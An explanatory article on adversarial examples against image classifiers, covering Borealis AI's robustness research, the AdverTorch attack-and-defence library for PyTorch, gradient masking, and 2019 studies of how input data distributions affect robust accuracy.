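# Borealis AI's adversarial robustness research and the AdverTorch library

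## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the Borealis AI group

Borealis AI, now called RBC Borealis, is the artificial intelligence research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC). From 2017 a small group there studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies them. The group wrote AdverTorch, an open-source toolbox of attacks and defences for the PyTorch deep learning framework. It also published papers on what measured robustness depends on and how to train more robust models. Nearly all of this work concerns image classifiers, which are networks that assign labels to pictures based on their pixel values.

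### Perturbations, norms and margins

An RBC Borealis article introduces adversarial examples with a photograph of a panda. Adding a very faint pattern to the photograph makes a neural network label it a bucket, although it looks unchanged to a person. The pattern is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input computed to make a model give a wrong output. According to the article, similar attacks also work on speech recognition and malware detection, and can be expected wherever they could be profitable, such as in fraud detection and identity recognition. This partly explains why a bank took an interest.

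A network receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. An image from CIFAR10, a standard test set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length, and researchers usually measure its size with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole list. Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. Switching one value from 0 to 1 has size 1 in both norms. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 is smaller than that in the ℓ∞ norm, at about 0.031, but larger in the ℓ2 norm, at about 1.74.

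The tester then fixes a perturbation size, ε, the largest change an attack may make in the chosen norm. The usual ℓ∞ choice for CIFAR10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale for pixel values. For MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, it is 0.3. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given ε, and the figure means very little unless both are reported.

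Another way to describe robustness starts from the single input. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the margin of an input x with true label y as

d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ such that the model misclassifies x + δ.

The δ that attains this minimum is the shortest successful perturbation. An input the model already misclassifies has a margin of zero. If anyone could compute margins exactly, robust accuracy at a given ε would be the share of test inputs with a margin larger than ε.

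### A linear classifier, worked through

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a linear model, not just a deep network, has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "panda" if the score is positive and "bucket" if it is negative. One panda image scores 0.5, and an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.0314. The attacker lowers the score most by darkening every pixel value with a positive weight and brightening every one with a negative weight. If no value is too close to 0 or 1 to move that far, each change lowers the score by only 0.000314, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. The score falls to about −0.46, so the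 classifier answers "bucket".

Reversing the same calculation gives the margin. The attacker needs a shift of exactly 0.5, so the ℓ∞ margin is 0.5/30.72 ≈ 0.0163, or about 4.15/255. The input is therefore robust at ε = 4/255 but not at 5/255. Dividing 0.5 by the Euclidean length of the weights, 0.554, gives an ℓ2 margin of about 0.90.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017, far less than the 0.5 the attacker needs. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise, it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial ones.

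With weights of average size m on n inputs, the score shifts by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each pixel stays the same. With MNIST's 784 inputs, the same weights and ε would move the score by only about 0.25, and the model would still classify the image as a panda. Real linear models do fail in this way at a larger ε. A logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of adversarial ones at ε = 0.25.

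### From one gradient step to adversarial training

A neural network is not linear, but an attacker can treat it as roughly linear close to a given input. The tool for this is the loss L(θ, x, y), the quantity that training tries to make small. It is high when a network with parameters θ gives the true label y a low probability. Its gradient with respect to x tells the attacker how the loss responds to each pixel value. The one-step gradient sign attack moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

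x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

On the linear classifier this is exactly the attack just worked through, and no attack within the same ε can do better. On a network the gradient changes along the way, so one long stride may end up somewhere useless. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short strides and looks at the gradient again after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. In the ℓ∞ case, if a value has moved more than ε from its original, the projection puts it back at the limit. Attackers often start from a random point inside the allowed region and run the whole procedure several times.

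Both formulas need the gradient of the target model. An attack computed on the target is a white-box attack. An attacker without access to the target's gradient can compute a perturbation on another model and try it on the target, which is a transfer attack. Transfer attacks work more often than one might expect, because models with different architectures tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples.

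Adversarial training turns the attack into a source of training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mix of clean digits and gradient sign examples, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The version that most later work builds on comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

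min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization finds the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimization finds parameters that keep the average loss over the data low under these perturbations. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the network on each batch of images, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images with their original labels. With a ten-step attack, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in normal training. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need to be considerably larger than networks that only have to classify clean images.

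*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) reports how well adversarial training worked in 2017. Under PGD attack, adversarially trained networks had 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, but 45.8% on CIFAR10 at the much smaller ε = 8/255. With standard training, clean accuracy on the two datasets differs by less than three percentage points, so the gap in robustness was a puzzle, and the Borealis AI group investigated it.

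### Why robust accuracy is easy to overstate

In practice, researchers only approximate the inner maximum. The loss of a deep network, as a function of δ, has many separate peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one it starts beneath. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The peaks were far apart but had very similar heights, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. The experiment is decent evidence, but only about what a gradient-following search can find.

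The resulting error always overstates robustness. A successful perturbation proves that an input is not robust, but an input that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to a better one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Weaker attacks give higher figures, so a developer who tests with one gradient step instead of forty will usually report higher robust accuracy for the same defence.

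Gradient masking is the extreme case, in which a defence hides useful gradients so that attacks fail although the model is not robust. Suppose the linear classifier first rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/255. Ordinary stored images already consist of such multiples, so clean accuracy doesn't change. But a rounding function is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero and the gradient sign attack returns the original image. Robust accuracy now appears to equal clean accuracy. The old perturbation of 8/255 still works, however, because it is a whole number of levels. Rounding leaves it unchanged, and the classifier still labels the panda a bucket. An attacker could find this perturbation by computing the attack on the classifier without the rounding step.

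Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that most of the recent defences they examined relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke nearly all of those. To attack a defence with a rounding step, they keep the rounding when running the model forwards and ignore it when computing the gradient. They also listed symptoms of obfuscated gradients, including transfer attacks that beat white-box attacks (an attacker who knows more should never do worse), one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, and a success rate that hardly rises with ε. Adversarial training with PGD showed none of these problems in their tests.

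*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later fails. The defence it examined had a loss surface so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed against it, and existing tests would have exposed the problem. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which appeared after the Borealis AI papers, responded to such failures by introducing AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

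### The group at Borealis AI

RBC hired Foteini Agrafioti, the founder of a biometrics company, in May 2016. RBC Borealis describes her as the institute's co-founder and head (*Foteini Agrafioti*). The bank opened the machine learning lab that October, at first under the name RBC Research. In January 2017, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton became the lab's head academic adviser, and the bank planned a second lab in Edmonton (RBC, 2017). When the lab took the name Borealis AI, its remit widened beyond banking to broader societal issues, according to RBC Borealis. Much later, the bank merged the institute with its data teams to form today's RBC Borealis.

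Gavin Weiguang Ding's team began focused work on robustness in 2017, and he was the first author of most of the work that followed. Luyu Wang and Xiaomeng Jin wrote the AdverTorch report, *advertorch v0.1* (2019), with him and also worked on the study of input data distributions. Kry Yik Chau Lui and Ruitong Huang co-authored that study and the paper on MMA training, which fits a separate perturbation size to each training example. Yash Sharma worked on MMA training while at Borealis AI and led a study of low-frequency perturbations, which are smooth changes spread across an image. Marcus Brubaker, a computer vision professor at York University, also wrote with the group. Borealis AI (2018) announced that February that he would oversee its research team in Toronto.

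Huang worked on adversarial training before Borealis AI existed. In November 2015, as a researcher at the University of Alberta, he and three colleagues posted a paper titled *Learning With Adversary*. Its later version, *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015), states the same min-max training objective that Mądry and colleagues made standard 19 months after the first posting, and credits Goodfellow and colleagues with a special case of it. Instead of using PGD, Huang and his colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation and solved the inner problem for that approximation in a single step, which in the ℓ∞ norm gives the gradient sign attack.

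The 2015 paper also gives a way to estimate the length of the shortest perturbation that changes a label. For each wrong class, it divides the network's lead for the right class by a measure of how fast that lead can shrink, then takes the smallest result. This is the same calculation as 0.5/30.72 in the linear example, applied to a network. Maximising that length later became the objective of MMA training.

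The group first posted the MMA training paper in December 2018, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted it for 2020. The AdverTorch report followed in February 2019, and the studies of input data distributions (ICLR 2019) and low-frequency perturbations came out the same year.

The institute appears to have since stopped researching the subject. The publications that RBC Borealis listed on its website in July 2026 ran up to 2025, and none of the titles concerned adversarial perturbations. Two used the word "robust" in other senses, one in a time-series forecasting paper co-written by Lui and the other in a paper on recommendation systems that start from a language model's noisy guesses. The papers the website shows from ICML 2024, another large machine learning conference, and from ICLR 2025 are also on other topics. The website may omit an occasional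 workshop paper, but it is unlikely to omit a continuing research programme. The institute's stated research areas are now asynchronous temporal models, learning in competing markets and "Machine Intelligence beyond Predictive ML". RBC Borealis still listed AdverTorch first among its open-source toolboxes in September 2026.

Other researchers still study adversarial examples. A running list at Waseda University includes 2,806 new preprints on the subject from mid-September 2025 to the start of September 2026, but a text classifier picks the entries, so some are probably about something else.

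## AdverTorch: a PyTorch toolbox for attacks and defences

When Ding's team began its robustness work in 2017, it knew of two Python libraries of attacks, CleverHans and Foolbox. According to RBC Borealis, neither suited the team. CleverHans worked only with Google's TensorFlow, while the team preferred PyTorch. TensorFlow also used static graphs at the time, so a programmer had to declare the whole calculation before running it, which made attacks hard for newcomers to follow. PyTorch builds the graph as the code runs, so an attack reads like ordinary Python. Foolbox attacked one image at a time and lacked both the PGD attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm.

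Speed matters most in adversarial training, which attacks every training image again on each pass through the data. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a 40-step attack on one image at a time takes 2.4 million gradient calculations per pass. With batches of 100, a graphics processor needs only 24,000 calculations, though each one is larger.

Ding and colleagues set three goals for AdverTorch: a simple interface shared by all attacks and defences, short reference implementations that use PyTorch's dynamic graphs, and fast execution on graphics processors for algorithms that run an attack inside the training loop. They released it under the LGPL, a licence that lets anyone use the library but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share their changes on the same terms.

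### How an attack works in code

Every attack in AdverTorch has three core components. `predict` is the function under attack, usually a classifier that returns a score for each class. `loss_fn` computes the loss from those scores and a label. The `perturb` method takes inputs x and labels y and returns the perturbed inputs. The attack also stores the lowest and highest values an input may take, normally 0 and 1.

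In the gradient sign attack, `perturb` first checks its inputs. If the caller gives no labels, an untargeted attack uses the model's own predictions. The rest takes a few lines, which run on a whole batch at once:

1. `xadv = x.requires_grad_()` makes PyTorch track how later results depend on the pixel values.
2. `outputs = self.predict(xadv)` runs the model and stores the class scores.
3. `loss = self.loss_fn(outputs, y)` computes the loss. The default is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the label, summed over the batch.
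4. `loss = -loss` runs only if the attacker wants one particular wrong label. In that case y holds the wanted label, and raising the negated loss makes it more likely.
5. `loss.backward()` computes the gradient.
6. `grad_sign = xadv.grad.detach().sign()` keeps only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value.
7. `xadv = xadv + self.eps * grad_sign` moves each value by ε in that direction.
8. `clamp` puts any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 back at its edge.

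For the linear panda classifier, step 6 gives −1 where the weight is positive and +1 where it is negative, and step 7 produces the perturbation worked out by hand earlier.

The PGD attack repeats these steps with a smaller step size and projects the result back to within ε each time. AdverTorch keeps this loop in a separate function, `perturb_iterative`, which does not depend on the particular model or loss as long as `loss_fn` accepts whatever `predict` returns. A very different attack, `FastFeatureAttack`, can therefore use the same loop. It takes a source image, such as a panda, and a guide image, such as a bucket, and changes the panda until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of the bucket. Here `predict` returns the activations of one chosen layer, `y` holds that layer's activations for the guide image, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the two.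 The steps now reduce the loss instead of increasing it.

Ding and colleagues also describe a perturbation that fools model A's classification and model B's feature representation at the same time. The user makes `predict` return both outputs as a pair, makes y a matching pair of targets, and writes a loss that combines them, leaving the loop unchanged. Later code in AdverTorch's *iterative gradient approximation* module, a black-box attack that estimates gradients, reuses the loop by importing the same function.

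### What version 0.1 contains

The first version had 14 attacks and six preprocessing defences.

| Type | Classes | Method |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | `GradientAttack`, `GradientSignAttack` | Move the input once, along the gradient or its sign |
| Repeated steps within ε | `L2BasicIterativeAttack`, `LinfBasicIterativeAttack`, `L2PGDAttack`, `LinfPGDAttack`, `MomentumIterativeAttack` | Take many small steps; the PGD attacks can start at a random point, and the momentum attack carries over part of its earlier steps |
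| Search for a short perturbation | `CarliniWagnerL2Attack`, `LBFGSAttack` | Trade the size of the change against the success of the attack |
| Feature matching | `FastFeatureAttack` | Imitate another image's internal representation |
| Spatial | `SpatialTransformAttack` | Shift pixels slightly instead of recolouring them |
| Selected pixels | `SinglePixelAttack`, `LocalSearchAttack`, `JacobianSaliencyMapAttack` | Pick out influential pixels and change those |
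| Preprocessing defences | `JPEGFilter`, `BitSqueezing`, `MedianSmoothing2D`, `ConvSmoothing2D`, `AverageSmoothing2D`, `GaussianSmoothing2D` | Compress, coarsen or blur the image before the model receives it |

The attacks differ greatly in how much computation they need. By default, PGD takes 40 steps, while the Carlini-Wagner attack takes up to 10,000 in each of nine rounds, according to AdverTorch's documentation. RBC Borealis's article mistakenly lists the Jacobian saliency map attack as gradient-free, since a Jacobian is a table of derivatives (here, of the class scores with respect to the pixels).

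Each defence is a PyTorch module, so a user can place it in front of a classifier and treat the pair as a new model. `MedianSmoothing2D`, for example, replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks.

### Attacking through a step with no useful gradient

Some of these defences cause gradient masking. Bit squeezing, for example, rounds pixel values to fewer levels, much like the rounding step added to the panda classifier earlier. AdverTorch therefore includes a wrapper for Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues used against such defences.

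Let d be the preprocessing step and f the classifier, so that the defended model computes f(d(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to x is

J_d(x)ᵀ · ∇L(d(x)),

where J_d is the table of derivatives of d, and ∇L(d(x)) is the gradient with respect to the preprocessed image. If d rounds, J_d is zero and so is the product. `BPDAWrapper` still runs d itself in the forward direction, so the model classifies the truly preprocessed image. In the backward direction it replaces J_d with the derivatives of another function g, which the user supplies. The user can also specify the backward step directly.

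The usual choice for g is the identity, g(x) = x, whose derivative is 1. In the panda example with rounding, a pixel with weight 0.01 then contributes 1 × 0.01 to the gradient of the score instead of 0 × 0.01, and the gradient sign attack works again. The identity is a good stand-in only when d returns roughly the image it received, as rounding and mild JPEG compression do. The linear smoothing filters don't need the wrapper, because PyTorch can differentiate them exactly.

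### Adversarial training and the settings to report

Version 0.1 of AdverTorch included one example of robust training, a script for adversarial training on MNIST. Before training starts, the script creates an ℓ∞ PGD attack on the model with ε = 0.3, 40 steps of size 0.01 and a random starting point. For each batch, it calls `adversary.perturb` on the clean images and their labels, clears any parameter gradients left by the attack's backward passes, and takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images.

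RBC Borealis's article illustrates this step with the wrong code, an evaluation loop. The snippet generates perturbed images, then turns off gradient tracking, adds up the test loss and counts correct predictions, so a reader who copied it would never update the model.

Ding and colleagues asked anyone who publishes results from the toolbox to state its major and minor version number and the attack's detailed settings. For an untargeted ℓ∞ PGD attack, these settings are the loss function, ε, the number of steps, the step size and whether the start is random. The defaults show why this is necessary. AdverTorch's documentation gives a default ε of 0.3 for PGD in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. In the ℓ∞ norm, this is the standard, demanding test for MNIST. In the ℓ2 norm, changing a single pixel value by 0.3 uses up the whole allowance, and changing every value of a CIFAR10 image by 8/255 would take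 about six times as much. A tester who kept the ℓ2 default would report a misleadingly high robust accuracy.

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) is a good recent example of this kind of reporting, though it uses a different library. It gives the library version, norm, ε, number of steps and step size for its attacks, which lets a reader check how strong each attack is. Its ℓ∞ PGD attack has ε = 0.1 but takes only five steps of 2/255, so no pixel value can move more than about 0.039 from its random starting point. The attack can therefore reach less than half of the range that ε allows, and it is weaker than a reader would expect from ε alone.

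### Upkeep

The team checked some of its attacks against the versions in Foolbox and CleverHans. Two of them, `FastFeatureAttack` and `JacobianSaliencyMapAttack`, passed with an earlier version of CleverHans but failed with a later one. According to AdverTorch's README, the developers are investigating, and the test suite skips both. A mismatch alone doesn't show which library is wrong, but anyone who uses these attacks should check the results independently.

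AdverTorch covered robust training only through examples. Ding and colleagues explained that the training algorithms were not yet standardised and varied in ways that made them hard to turn into modules, so they planned to add reference scripts instead.

The developers wrote AdverTorch for Python 3.6 and PyTorch 0.4.1 and 1.0.0. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source repositories, dates the last code push to September 14, 2023. The site's May 2025 copy of the README still described the project as under active development, with support for TensorFlow and future PyTorch versions to come.

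Newer PyTorch versions have caused trouble. An iterative attack must clear the old gradient before each step, because PyTorch otherwise adds the new one to it. PyTorch used to supply a small function for this, `zero_gradients`. In the forum thread *From torch.autograd.gradcheck import zero_gradients*, a user who had upgraded from PyTorch 1.8 to 1.9.0 could no longer import it. Someone replied that a refactoring had removed the function and suggested copying it into one's own code. Borealis AI's *Issues* page for AdverTorch has a December 2021 report of the same import error and an April 2024 report of a related one, in which the missing function should have come from AdverTorch's own utilities. A copy of AdverTorch on the package host Gemfury avoids the first error by defining the function itself. This fix takes only a few lines, but new users have to know about it.

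### Uptake and rival libraries

On October 29, 2024, AdverTorch had 1,303 stars and 197 forks on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, which also counted 243 commits by 22 people. By mid-May 2025, the repository had gained 33 stars and two forks. Stars accumulate, so they are a better measure of past interest than of present use.

Two of the contributors, Francesco Croce and Jérôme Rony, became prominent in testing robustness. Croce co-wrote the paper that introduced AutoAttack. Rony developed DDN, a fast attack that searches for perturbations with a small ℓ2 norm, and later co-wrote a rival attack library and a large comparison of attacks.

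The group used AdverTorch for its own papers on input data distributions and MMA training. *DeepRobust* (2020), which introduced another PyTorch library of attacks and defences, cites it, and the survey *Trustworthy AI* (2021) recommends it as a source of popular attacks on images. *Attacks on the neural network and defense methods* (2024) reports that AdverTorch's defences failed to protect a network trained on audio data. The paper says this is probably because the defences were meant for image sets such as MNIST and CIFAR. The code supports this explanation, because `MedianSmoothing2D` slides a window over height and width, which a raw sound recording doesn't have.

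Recent papers often use other libraries. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses Torchattacks for all its attacks, including AutoAttack, and the *Foveation-Guided* paper also uses Torchattacks for its attacks. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) uses PGD from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), partly because ART works with the paper's continual learning library. *QShield* (2026) lists both Torchattacks and ART among its tools. Four papers are too few to establish market shares, but in each case PyTorch, the framework AdverTorch is built on, was either available or supported by the chosen library.

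The closest alternative to AdverTorch is *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), a PyTorch library that requires inputs between 0 and 1 and a model that returns a single vector of class scores per image. AdverTorch lets the user set the input range and allows `predict` to return features or pairs of outputs. This flexibility is of little use to someone who only wants to test an ordinary classifier.

ART is much broader than AdverTorch. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn et al., 2018) lists support for TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch and several libraries for decision trees and other classical models. ART also detects adversarial inputs and poisoned training data, meaning data that an attacker has tampered with before training. To support these frameworks, it wraps each model in a classifier object that exchanges NumPy arrays with the attack code, whereas AdverTorch uses PyTorch tensors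 throughout. ART's MIT licence places fewer conditions on reuse than AdverTorch's LGPL.

Foolbox and CleverHans no longer have the limitations that led the team to write AdverTorch. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* documentation describes attacks that take a vector of labels, one for each input in a batch. Later versions of both libraries run on PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, another Google framework.

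### Independent tests of attack libraries

Two large studies have examined whether attack libraries work as intended. Neither lists AdverTorch among the libraries tested, but both are useful for evaluating competing libraries.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found an error in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. PGD can cross into a region where the model is wrong and then step out of it again. All four libraries returned the last point even when an earlier one had fooled the model, so a tester would count a successful attack as a failure and overstate robust accuracy. In a separate test on a Windows malware detector, the same kind of failure affected 12% of the samples. The fix is to return the best point found during the attack.

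In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original authors' code. They allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their optimality score measures how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbations that any of the attacks found, with a maximum of 100%.

The same attack could score very differently between implementations. On CIFAR10, with perturbations measured by the sum of all pixel changes, APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% in the original code and 26% in ART's version. By default, ART restarted the attack five times and the original only once, so ART's version used up its passes before it had tried small perturbations. Extra restarts would do no harm without a cap on passes, so the low score reflects a default that uses many passes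 more than faulty mathematics. Other problems were bugs. In Torchattacks, for example, a label-indexing error could crash the DeepFool attack on a batch.

High-scoring implementations came mostly from Foolbox, the original authors and AdvLib, a library by Rony and another *AttackBench* researcher. This conflict of interest is mild because anyone can check the length of a perturbation. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), repeats the warning about crashes and differing implementations, and adds that some libraries cannot use a separate ε for each input. Of the six libraries Cinà and colleagues tested, they had found this feature only in AdvLib. AdverTorch's code for random starting points does, however, accept a separate ε for each image, as MMA training requires.

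The copy of AdverTorch on Gemfury contains an error of its own in `ChooseBestAttack`, a later addition that runs several attacks and is supposed to return the best result for each image. The code starts with an all-black image and overwrites it only if an attack raises the loss above its value on the clean input. By default, the loss depends only on whether the model is wrong. If an image withstands every attack, the code therefore returns the black image, which is far outside the permitted ε and which the model will usually misclassify. This makes the model look less robust than it is, whereas most errors in attack code make a model look more robust.

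## Two 2019 studies of what robustness scores depend on

In their study of input data distributions, Ding and colleagues changed the pixel values of images while keeping their content, and this moved robust accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. The greater complexity of photographs compared with handwritten digits therefore can't fully explain the gap in robust accuracy between CIFAR10 and MNIST. A second Borealis AI study from 2019 looked at the perturbations instead of the images, and found that leading defences gave little protection against smooth ones.

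### Two boundaries, one clean accuracy

Suppose an input consists of d independent random numbers, each distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if the first number is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A classifier that applies this rule makes no errors on clean inputs. An attacker who can change each number by up to ε succeeds only if the first number is within ε of 1/2, so the robust error (the share of inputs that an attack can get misclassified) is 2ε.

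Now let the label depend on the sum S of all the values, with the boundary at d/2. The correct rule is again perfect on clean inputs, but the attacker can add ε to every value, or subtract it, and shift the sum by dε. The attack fails only if S is further than that from its mean, d/2. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often this happens:

P(|S − d/2| ≥ dε) ≤ Var(S) / (dε)²

The variance of S is the sum of d separate variances. The proof uses 1/4 for each, the largest variance that a number between 0 and 1 can have, so Var(S) is at most d/4 and

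robust error ≥ 1 − (d/4) / (d²ε²) = 1 − 1/(4dε²).

For CIFAR10's 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the first boundary gives a robust error of 6.3% and the second at least 91.7%. The second figure understates the error because it assumes a larger variance than a uniform variable's 1/12. With the correct variance, the standard deviation of the sum is 16, and the attacker can shift the sum by 96, enough to move practically every input across the boundary.

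Ding and colleagues present the second case as a transformed copy of the first. An invertible map carries each half of the input cube to the matching half on either side of the new boundary. Such a map can't change the best achievable clean accuracy, because a classifier could undo the map and then apply the old rule. It can change distances, though, and robustness depends on them. The bound also requires the map to keep the data uniform, which invertibility alone doesn't ensure. Another invertible map could squeeze the two classes into opposite corners of the cube, far from the boundary, and the robust error would be zero. Maps that keep the data uniform do exist, because the halves have equal volume.

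If data are spread uniformly over the cube and ten classes are equally common, no perfectly accurate classifier can be robust. In any number of dimensions, at least 99.4% of the cube's points lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of any region that fills 90% of it. For each class, the other nine fill 90% of the cube, so at most 0.6% of all points belong to that class and are safe from attacks of that size. Across all ten classes, at least 94% of inputs are therefore open to attack. The ℓ2 distance of 0.5 is less than a third of the length of a change of 8/255 to every CIFAR10 value.

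Real images are not uniformly distributed, and one simple dataset behaves in the opposite way. Ding and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 and trained a network with a method that can prove, for individual inputs, that no perturbation up to ε = 0.3 changes the network's answer. The network had 97.65% clean accuracy and a proven robust error of at most 3.00%. On the original digits, the same method could only guarantee a robust error of at most 37.70%. Part of this gap comes from the method, which can fail to prove that a robust input is robust. A PGD attack on an adversarially trained network for the original digits raised its error to only 4.9%.

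The rounded digits are safe because a black pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 is still closer to 0 than to 1, so a classifier that rounds its input recovers the original image exactly. This rounding removes the perturbation, whereas rounding to the nearest 1/255 in the panda example only hid the gradient.

### Retraining on altered images

To test the idea on CIFAR10, the team saturated the images. Each pixel value x becomes

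x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p),

where p is the saturation level. Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, higher levels push values towards 0 or 1, and an infinite level leaves nothing else. At level 16, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and 0.4 becomes 0.09. The team altered MNIST in the other direction, blurring the digits so that their sharp edges turned grey. For every version of the data, they trained new networks and tested them on that same version, using AdverTorch's PGD attack. No model therefore had to cope with a kind of image it had not seen in training.

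| CIFAR10 saturation level | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

In their main text, Ding and colleagues report that robust accuracy rises from 43.2% to 79.7% by saturation level 16, while the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy falls from 85.4% to 80.0%. Their appendix lists those final figures under infinite saturation instead, but the difference is trivial. In the appendix's MNIST results, robust accuracy fell from 98.1% for rounded digits to 95.1% for the originals and 83.1% for the most heavily blurred ones, while clean accuracy with standard training stayed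 between 98.5% and 99.3%.

The gain on CIFAR10 comes with a loss of accuracy on clean images, where the adversarially trained network scores 13 points below the standard one at level 16. It does about as well as networks given only zeros and ones, which suggests that it has learned to rely only on whether each value is above or below the middle of the range.

Undoing the saturation shows what has happened to the attack. At level 16, a change of 8/255 to the saturated image lets the attacker darken a white value in the original picture from 1 to about 0.80, but cannot bring a value of 0.6 below about 0.55. The same ε is a different test on each version of the data, so comparing robust accuracies across datasets at a common ε can mislead. (MMA training later dropped the single ε even within one dataset.)

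Saturation is an artificial change, but cameras and photo software make similar ones. Gamma correction, which adjusts exposure, replaces each pixel value x with x^γ. Ding and colleagues varied γ from 0.6, which brightens the image, to 1.4, which darkens it. The clean accuracy of networks with standard training hardly changed, while both the clean and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. A developer could therefore measure good robustness on one set of photographs and much lower robustness on the same scenes at another exposure.

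Robustness scores also depend on the choice of benchmark. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, is meant as a harder replacement for MNIST. The team made a second version by using an edge detector to reduce each picture to its outlines. With standard training, the outlines were harder to classify, at 88.3% clean accuracy against 92.7% for the full pictures. Under attack, the outlines did better, with 86.6% robust accuracy against 65.3% for the full pictures.

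### Why simple explanations fall short

Saturation limits how an attacker can change an image. If a pixel value is already 0, the attacker can only raise it, which halves the available range, and these halvings multiply over thousands of values. On average, the region open to the attacker, or perturbable volume, is smaller around a fully saturated CIFAR10 image than around an original one by a factor of about 2^2,988. Ding and colleagues tested whether this difference explains the gain by letting PGD push values below 0 and above 1, which restores the full volume. Robust accuracy at level 16 stayed at 79.4%, and the largest drop was on rounded MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%. The extra volume helps the attacker little, probably because pushing values beyond black and white does little to make one object look like another.

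Distance between classes looks more promising, but it can't explain the differences in robust accuracy on its own. Saturation moves images further apart, and across the altered datasets a larger ℓ2 distance between classes generally went with higher robust accuracy. To isolate distance, the team shrank the pixel values of the original and rounded MNIST images towards mid-grey until their classes were exactly as close together as those of blurred MNIST. At that distance, 6.85, robust accuracy was 89.6% for the blurred digits, 94.9% for the shrunken originals and 98.5% for the shrunken rounded digits. In the rounded set, the two pixel values had moved to about 0.1 and 0.9, so a change of 0.3 still cannot move either past 0.5, which the average distance between whole images doesn't measure.

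The network was not too small, either. On the original CIFAR10, the largest network withstood the attack on 90.3% of its training images but only 43.2% of the test images. For a network a quarter as wide, the figures were 50.4% and 45.5%. The largest network's robustness on its training images didn't carry over to new ones. Adding training images kept improving robust accuracy on CIFAR10, but on MNIST the gains stopped at about 27,000 images.

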